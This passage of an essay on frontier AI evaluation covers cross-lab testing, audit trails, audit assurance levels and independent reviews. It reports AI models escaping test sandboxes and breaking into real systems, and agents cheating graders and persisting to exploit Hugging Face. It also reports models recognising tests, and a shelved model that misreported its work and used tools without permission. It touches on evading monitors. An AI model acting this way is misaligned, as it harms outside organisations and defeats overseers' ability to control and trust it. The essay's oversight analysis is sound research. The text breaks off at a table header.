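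Anthropic's tests found no seriously misaligned models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI said the findings broadly matched its own research priorities, so the outside test gave some support to its existing views.

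Because the labs had no common procedure, Anthropic's tests could cover subjects that OpenAI did not prioritize, such as whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior", and OpenAI valued the new scenarios. A single agreed list of tests would have made the labs' scores easier to compare, but each lab would have learned less about what its own tests missed.

### Why the next round of cross-testing stalled

The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* that the two labs later came close to a further agreement to stress-test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes a second-hand account that the deal got as far as contracts and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". Elon Musk proposed something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

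Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests why a lab might decline, although nobody has confirmed that these reasons ended the deal. A rival that tests a model learns where the model's safeguards fail. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. If the rival warns of a danger and the lab releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit, and Musk said that the liability "would be enormous".

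Liability discourages a lab from volunteering for another lab's tests, but it would also make the other lab's warning effective. Suppose Anthropic told OpenAI in writing that a new model gave novices serious help with a virus. OpenAI would then have a strong financial reason to fix the problem before release, because it could be held liable for ignoring the warning. A law that required every lab to accept such tests would keep that pressure and remove the advantage of staying out. Chemical companies have less reason to avoid outside tests, because an independent laboratory can test a pesticide without learning how to compete with its maker.

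### Warnings shared through the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

This gives the labs a common channel for warnings, but not instructions for running a test. If Lab B finds a prompt that defeats its own safeguards, it can tell Lab A. Lab A can try the prompt on its own model the same day, so it doesn't need to trust Lab B's procedures. Lab A would find it much harder to check a report that Lab B looked for flaws and found none, and mutual acceptance matters for that kind of result. The members exchange the information privately, so outsiders cannot judge how much they share or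 how often it leads to a fix.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill to protect this kind of exchange. It would give AI companies a narrow exemption from antitrust law for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defense bill. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. If he is right, fear of antitrust law is a weak reason for a company to withhold information about a dangerous flaw.

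### Joint tests by government institutes

Government testers have come closer to building common methods. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They ran separate tests that complemented each other.

A wider network of institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and Canada, has also run joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its use of several languages. The second, published in June 2025, tested how models responded to harmful requests in ten languages. It found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English and that automated graders still needed human checks. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, in order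 to improve the testing methods rather than judge the models.

These exercises resemble the trials in which several laboratories run a new chemical test before it becomes official. Such trials are slow, but before a government accepts another's AI test results, it needs to know whether two institutes would get the same answer.

In 2026 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested models from more than one lab under the same conditions. The models had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. OpenAI reports that the institute started the test on 25 July and told the company on 3 August that some models had gone beyond the permitted scope. Of 19 such events, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. Readers can't tell from these counts which lab's models are safer unless they also know how many attempts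 each model made. But the institute's quick report gave both labs a problem to investigate without either having to rely on a competitor for the information.

Only one institute ran this test, so it doesn't show that governments are ready to accept each other's results. To show that, the American institute would have to rely on the British result and state the conditions under which it would do so.

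### Which parts of the chemical system does AI have?

The AI field has made the most progress on laboratory practice. It has only partial agreement on test methods, and it has no system in which governments inspect labs and evaluate each other's inspectors.

| Part of the OECD system | What AI has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | Some tests that several labs use, and joint trials by government institutes | Required formats, and proof that the tests detect the danger |
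| Agreed laboratory practice | STREAM's reporting criteria and the European chapter's rules on records | One code that labs in every major country must follow |
| Inspection, with mutual evaluation of inspectors | Government model testers and a growing number of outside evaluators | National inspectors of labs' procedures, whom other countries check |

Labs could complete the code of practice fairly quickly, since they already know how to record a model's version, the prompts and the scoring. Agreed methods will take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that people question both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Inspection depends less on the science, so governments could start it before the tests are good. Inspectors could at least discover whether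 a lab had, like IBT, invented its results.

Requiring labs to accept each other's results would be premature, because a second, different test is currently one of the few ways to find out that the first one missed something.

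## How can an outsider tell that the procedure was followed?

Lab A cannot watch Lab B test its models, so it has to rely on Lab B's records and on people who have seen more, such as auditors and Lab B's own staff.

### What an audit trail should contain

For the virology test, a useful audit trail would need at least these parts:

| Part of the record | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
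| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the weights tested on 3 March | Whether customers are using the same model |
| Test set-up | Harder question format, safety filters off, no web search | Whether the score is comparable with another lab's |
| Raw outputs | Every answer the model gave | Whether the grader marked the answers correctly |
| Changes | Engineers retrained the model on 9 March | Whether the test result is out of date |
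| Exceptions | A manager allowed five days of outside testing instead of 20, and gave a reason | How often the lab sets its own rules aside |
| Sign-offs | Who approved the release, when, and what they had read | Whether approval came before the launch |

Raw outputs take up the most space, so a lab may be tempted to keep only the scores. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a good reason to keep everything. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organizations. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. An honest record of the intended set-up would therefore have been wrong about the actual one.

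Anthropic discovered this from stored transcripts of what the models did. It searched about 141,000 of them and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, because they were assembling transcripts for an outside organization, METR, to read. It was in a set that the earlier search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

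Someone also has to compare the records of changes with what the lab believes is running, or the records won't reveal when a filter stopped covering something. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, and that it hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

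### How linked fingerprints reveal later edits

A lab could rewrite its records after an accident, but linked hashes make this detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a different one. In a linked log, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so editing an old entry changes every hash after it.

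Real hashes are long, so this example uses a simpler rule. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the new test score, and dividing by 97. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Date | Original score | Fingerprint | Score after the edit | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 61 | 61 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 March | 52 | 80 | 52 | 77 |
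| 5 March | 48 | 72 | 48 | 42 |

On 4 March, for example, 10 × 61 + 52 is 662, which leaves a remainder of 80 when divided by 97, so the fingerprint is 80. On 5 March Lab B sends the last fingerprint, 72, to Lab A. In April someone at Lab B changes the first score from 61 to 51 to hide that a version of the model had gone over the 60% limit. The log now ends in 42 instead of 72, so Lab A can see that somebody has altered it.

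A forger could beat the toy rule by changing a second score to bring the total back to 72. A good hash function makes that practically impossible. But Lab B must still give the fingerprint to someone outside, because otherwise it could recalculate the whole chain without anyone knowing. It must also do so often, because if it sends a fingerprint every Friday, it has up to a week to rewrite an entry.

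The method protects only what Lab B wrote down. If an engineer had typed 51 instead of 61 on 3 March, the chain would have ended in 42 from the start, and every later check would have succeeded. If Lab B ran a fourth test and never logged it, the three entries would still link. Lab B could also run the test ten times and record only the lowest score.

Outsiders need evidence from outside the log to find such gaps. The testing software can write entries automatically, which prevents mistyped scores. Auditors can also compare the log with records of computing power use, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls compute accounting. This is technically difficult and better at exposing a hidden training run than a short virology test that uses little computing power.

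### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026 with dozens of co-authors, describes what auditors would need in order to check a lab properly. It sets out eight principles:

1. Cover misuse, unintended behavior by AI, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.
2. Examine the whole company as well as individual models.
3. State how much confidence the audit justifies.
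4. Give auditors deep access under secure conditions.
5. Keep checking, and withdraw conclusions when the facts behind them change.
6. Use experts who are independent of the company.
7. Let auditors choose their own methods and criteria, and make their work traceable.
8. Report results in a standard form, with a full version for the board and sometimes for regulators.

The second principle addresses a common way for a correct audit to mislead, which is that readers apply its findings about one product to the whole company. Auditors might find that Lab B's public chatbot is well protected but never learn about an internal research version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Lab B might also guard its public service carefully but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed.

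For the third principle, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they may still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
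| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring and collusion between several parties | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

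At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors could report that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release gate. Lab A therefore needs at least AAL-2 to learn whether Lab B followed the procedure.

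The proposal recommends that frontier developers in general meet AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon meet AAL-2. It estimated that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

These levels are a process standard for auditors. They specify time, access and methods, but a poor team could have all three and still overlook a serious violation. One way to test a team would be to plant a false entry in a lab's records, with management's consent, and see whether the auditors notice it.

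### Where current audits fall on the scale

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's work on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out.

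METR's access to Anthropic varied a great deal in the autumn of 2026:

| Published | Subject | What METR had | What Anthropic could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Ten business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | It could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| 20 October | Risk from misaligned models | The internal Risk Report only | It could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
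| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | It could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

The September evaluation, which METR (2026) did without pay, fits AAL-1 closely. The October review had less direct evidence because the reviewers worked only from a document. The November assessment comes closer to AAL-2.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more ambitious arrangement. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*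 (2026). If the team stays for months, interviews staff across the company and repeats a sample of its tests, the work would reach AAL-2, but not AAL-3 unless the team could examine anything it wanted.

The same reviewer can also examine several labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Having the same people ask the same questions at each lab can make up for some of the differences between the labs' procedures.

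### Reviews of whether a lab kept its own rules

A narrower kind of audit checks only whether a lab obeyed its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues argue that such reviews can make labs more likely to keep their promises and reassure outsiders and a company's board. The reviews also cost money, put secrets at risk and could damage a lab's reputation.

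Homewood and colleagues describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each choice a lab must make about an outside compliance review, including who does the review, what they see, how they judge compliance and what they publish, so a lab could start with a small review and expand it. Lab A would need to know which options Lab B had chosen, because "an outside party reviewed our compliance" could describe any of them.

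A compliance review resembles an ISO/IEC certification audit, but it checks a lab against its own safety framework, which covers dangers such as biological weapons. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to roughly yearly reviews of whether it had followed the policy's procedures. These reviews would not have covered substantive outcomes, so they would not have checked whether the procedures were adequate.

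Vague commitments also weaken these reviews. If the framework says only that Lab B "may consider" outside testing, a reviewer has almost nothing to check.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

METR's recent reviews address the harder question of whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on eight main claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not really an independent check because Anthropic makes Claude.

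Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

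If the risk was low only because the models were not capable enough, that reason will weaken as models improve. Lab A would have to assess each new model's risk again, and even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the risk was still low. If strong safeguards had kept the risk low, Lab A could have asked whether the same safeguards protected the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Lab A is 80% sure that the risk is low. A reviewer would agree 90% of the time if it were low, but also 60% of the time if it were high. If the reviewer agrees, Lab A should then be about 86% sure (0.72 ÷ 0.84), a gain of only six points.

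Timing can also limit the evidence reviewers have. In March METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its confidence rested partly on knowing that the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents. Reviewers deciding whether to approve the release could not have had that evidence.

### What the public versions left out

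Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the public version omitted. The examples led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details about monitoring can help someone evade it, but the omission still made the monitoring look better than it was.

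The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two.

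Small differences like this matter when a framework depends on thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

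Even readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and list in general terms what it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted that evidence differently, but experts outside the arrangement could not see it.

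When an auditor cannot show its evidence, readers have to judge the auditor instead. They need to know who chose it, who paid it and what it would lose by reporting bad news.

### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

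- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated about 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

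Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the auditors' characters. Factories responded to the more honest audits by cutting pollution an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement equal to about a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

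The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or the repeat measurements would have achieved without the other. It does show that a mandatory outside audit can reveal very little of the truth if the company being audited controls the auditor's income.

### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, which was the worst feature of the old Gujarat system. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to report a score of 61% as 59% if the limit is 60%.

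Labs could copy the Gujarat reforms at little expense. If the accord's six signatories each paid for two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million per audit, they would put $12 million a year into a common fund, and an outside body would assign the auditors. A second team could then rerun a fifth of the tests on the same model versions. If the first team reported 52% and the second 64%, someone would have to explain the difference.

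An AI test is harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke, because small changes in prompts and scoring can change the result. The audit trail would have to record the set-up precisely enough for a second team to reproduce it. Far fewer people can test a frontier model than can measure smoke, so assigning auditors purely at random might send a biology lab's auditor to investigate computer security. The outside body could instead choose at random from teams qualified in each subject.

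*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests other protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. At AAL-3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. It also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

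Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, and METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by working unpaid. Critics think this is not nearly enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw from the audit.

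METR's record is a partial answer to this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The critical reviews of October and November came after Gyges wrote, and an organization that simply wanted to please Anthropic would not have published them. But the point about authority still stands, because Anthropic chose to let METR in and need not renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor after an unwelcome finding.

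A legal right of access would remove a lab's power to refuse outside evaluators, and a central fund would let METR or its competitors hire more people. Social ties between evaluators and lab staff are harder to avoid while so few people have the necessary expertise. Having two unconnected teams study the same question would at least show when one was unusually lenient.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

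Confidentiality is the main practical objection to deep access. An auditor that works for several labs could carry one lab's training methods to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic described its redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions protect its business and, on Anthropic's view of the race, may also protect the public. But the company could use the same reason to justify removing almost anything about how its research works.

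Other industries already let outsiders examine confidential information. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study the target's confidential data, but its members must take no part in commercial decisions that could benefit from it. AI auditors could work on the lab's premises and computers, and each auditor could see only part of the operation. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware that protected both the model and the tests. The trial involved only small systems that were not in public use.

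Lab A can get useful answers about Lab B's testing without learning Lab B's secrets. It could send an auditor a short list of questions, such as whether Lab B used the harder virology format, whether it tested the version now on sale, and how many exceptions it granted. The auditor would examine Lab B's full records and send back the answers. With a common procedure, both labs would already agree on what the questions mean.

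Someone other than the lab should also check the redactions. A regulator or a second auditor could read the full report and judge whether a well-informed reader of the public version would reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as a reader of the full one. Anthropic's description of its monitoring would have failed this test.

### What only employees can report

An auditor can't ask for the record of a test that nobody outside the lab knows about, but the engineer who ran the test can tell the auditor about it. Employees can also report that a manager pressed them to approve a release, or that staff wrote the safety document after the decision to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for protected channels for staff to report problems, and for rewards at the highest levels of assurance. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees of frontier developers who report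 serious dangers.

A shared procedure makes it easier to speak up. Without one, an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe has to defend a difficult judgement against more senior colleagues. If the rules require 20 days of outside testing and the testers got five, the engineer can report the dates. Auditors can then check the claim against access logs, which also protects the lab from false accusations.

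Whistleblowers are an unreliable safeguard. Employees may fear for their careers, and many own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden test has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If AI agents do most of the work and only two people know, that chance falls to about 10%.

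## Can a lab follow the procedure and still miss the danger?

Suppose the auditors confirm that Lab B ran the agreed virology test on the right version of its model and recorded the score honestly. That settles three of Lab A's four doubts. Lab A still has to ask whether the test would have detected a dangerous model.

A lab can complete a test and still miss a danger, because the test may measure the wrong ability, bring out too little of the right one, or be run on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science for governments, found that reliable testing before release had become harder since early 2025.

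### Measuring the wrong thing

A virology score is a poor measure of how much a model could help someone make a virus if the model can answer questions about laboratory work but can't guide a beginner through it, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. Lab A therefore can't assume that a model that fails an easy task will also fail a harder and more dangerous one.

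Labs also cannot test for dangers that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They add that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Even a good test of ability can miss bad conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI gave several models a very hard cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit flawed software to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of this improved their scores, so a reader who saw only the scores would not have noticed anything wrong.

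Most of the agents involved (copies of a model that each work on a task) had already found the right answer by cheating. OpenAI's grader checked the answer but not whether the agent had used the intended method. The scores could therefore overstate the skill OpenAI wanted to measure without reflecting the break-in at all.

### Drawing out too little

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better instructions, tools or more time to think. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. A tester might ask each virology question once and allow no web search, while a determined user would keep trying for weeks with every tool available.

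Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI found that some agents chose riskier strategies as they reasoned more. A cheaper version of the same test, with a tight limit on reasoning, might have shown little of this behavior.

Strong elicitation also makes a test more dangerous to run. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity to estimate the models' maximum ability. That was a sensible way to measure ability, but it removed a protection during the test.

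A test's set-up can greatly change its result. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into the systems around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Suppose a model breaks in during 5% of runs without them and 0.05% with them. Both figures would be correct, so under a standard that didn't specify the set-up, one lab could report 5% and another 0.05%.

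Testers can never prove that they tried hard enough, so finding no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one. METR doubts that its methods would detect a higher risk at Anthropic, which is a version of the same problem. Some companies have, in effect, treated an inconclusive test as a failed one. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

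### Models that recognize a test

Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Adding more test questions won't show how a model treats real users if the model can tell when it's being tested. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognizes a test, but only 70% when it thinks a real user is asking. Increasing the number of test questions from 100 to 10,000 would make the lab's audit trail look better and its estimate of the 99% more precise, but the lab still wouldn't find out about the 70%.

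OpenAI's investigation found that some agents read public material about ExploitGym and concluded that the right answer would not be enough, because the grader would also check how they had found it. Because of this mistaken belief, in many cases they kept trying to exploit Hugging Face's systems days after they had found the answer.

These agents were trying to raise their scores, not to look safe. But a model that can work out what a grader rewards could use the same skill to hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI learned what the agents were thinking by reading their step-by-step reasoning. A model that kept such thoughts out of its written reasoning would be harder to test.

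### How much is a pass worth?

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that remain because experts have no consensus from problems that remain because organizations don't do what experts already agree on. A shared procedure with good auditors helps mainly with the second kind.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are unsafe, and a gate stops 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. Then 20 unsafe models and 810 safe ones pass, so the chance that a model is unsafe is 10% before the gate and 2.4% (20 in 830) if it passes.

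Suppose the lab follows the procedure only 60% of the time and otherwise lets the model through. Of the 100 unsafe models, 40 skip the test and 12 of the other 60 pass it, so 52 get through, along with 846 safe models. The chance that a model that gets through is unsafe rises to 5.8%. That chance is even higher for a lab that always follows the procedure but whose test catches only 20% of unsafe models.

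| | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model with a pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches 80%, always followed | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Catches 80%, followed 60% of the time | 52 | 846 | 5.8% |
| Catches 20%, always followed | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |

An auditor who checked only whether labs followed their procedures would fail the lab that skips its good test 40% of the time and approve the lab that always runs its weak one. Yet Lab A would be safer using models from the lab with the good test. With these numbers, the good test is better as long as the lab runs it more than about 16% of the time.

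That comparison assumes the lab skips the gate at random. A lab is more likely to skip a test it expects the model to fail. In the extreme case, the 400 models that skip the gate include all 100 unsafe ones, and the chance of danger after a "pass" is 10.6%, slightly higher than with no gate. Conformity therefore matters most for the models that worry the lab's staff.

The gate also stops 170 models, 90 of which are safe. If more than half of alarms are false, staff will be tempted to explain away the next one, especially just before a launch.

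### When two labs share a blind spot

Lab A could protect itself by running a second test on Lab B's model. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test catches 80% of the 20 unsafe models that passed the first, leaving four. It also wrongly stops some of the remaining safe models, leaving 729. A model that passes both tests then has a 4 in 733 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.5%.

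If the tests have identical blind spots, the second gives the same result as the first for every model, and the chance stays at 2.4%. Most pairs of tests would fall in between. For example, if the second test made independent mistakes on safe models but caught only eight of the 20 unsafe ones, the chance would be 1.6%.

If a shared standard leads Lab A to replace its own independent test with a copy of Lab B's, Lab A faces more than four times the risk, even though it still has two passes on file. Critics of the bisphenol A decisions feared that regulators had put themselves in a similar position by relying on the same few studies.

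The harm grows when many labs make the same mistake. Suppose five labs train models with the same hidden flaw, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five labs use the same test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the flaw. If each lab uses a different test and the tests are independent, that chance falls to about one in 3,000. On average, one lab in five misses the flaw either way, so the benefit of using different tests depends on whether the labs that find the flaw warn the others.

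Supporters of common methods can fairly reply that shared errors are easier to find and fix. If five labs use five tests and get different scores, nobody can easily tell whether the models differ or the tests do. With one test, more people examine the same questions and grader, and every lab benefits when somebody fixes a fault. A single common test improved to catch about 96% of unsafe models would give as much confidence as two independent tests that each catch 80%. It would also wrongly stop 90 safe models, compared with 171 for the two tests together.

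The events of 2026 give both sides some support. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, which *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) lists among growing evidence about models from the leading labs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta made a similar disclosure. All three labs had overestimated their containment even though they had no common procedure for containing a model during a test, so separate procedures do not guarantee independent mistakes.

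The timing also suggests, but does not prove, that one lab's disclosure led others to look for the same failure. If so, the other labs benefited from learning about the error even though they did not share a test. A standard could require labs to tell each other promptly about every danger that a test missed. This would bring much of the benefit that supporters expect from common methods, while letting labs keep their second tests different.

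### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

The model had become worse in two other respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also proceed with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

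OpenAI's decision to drop the release is good evidence that a gate can stop a commercially valuable model. OpenAI tested the model's conduct as well as its abilities, and had the results before the launch. Comparing the model with its predecessor also helped, because OpenAI could see that the new one was less honest without needing to know exactly how much dishonesty is dangerous. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

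OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead of adjusting this model until it passed. Retesting a model after each small adjustment makes the test less reliable, because an unsafe model gets more chances to pass. If it has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Labs that share a standard should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed.

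Outsiders still don't know what standard the model had to meet. Jain described its faults only in words, so they can't tell how far it fell short or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results. Stopping one model also doesn't show how many unsafe models the same tests would miss. Deception is especially hard to measure this way, because a model that deceives well may also deceive the testers.

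The stop doesn't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous, either. In the calculation above, 80 of the 170 models that the gate stops are unsafe. A stop therefore raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 47%, which would be reason enough to hold it back.

Public pressure may also have influenced the decision, which came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, while OpenAI was under investigation in Alabama and its largest planned training run was on hold. A gate that works under those conditions might be easier to override when there is less public scrutiny and a rival is about to launch.

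### The test that OpenAI did not stop

The Hugging Face incident happened earlier in a model's life, during testing. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that they could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

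People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests or monitor them more closely.

| When | What they saw | What they did |
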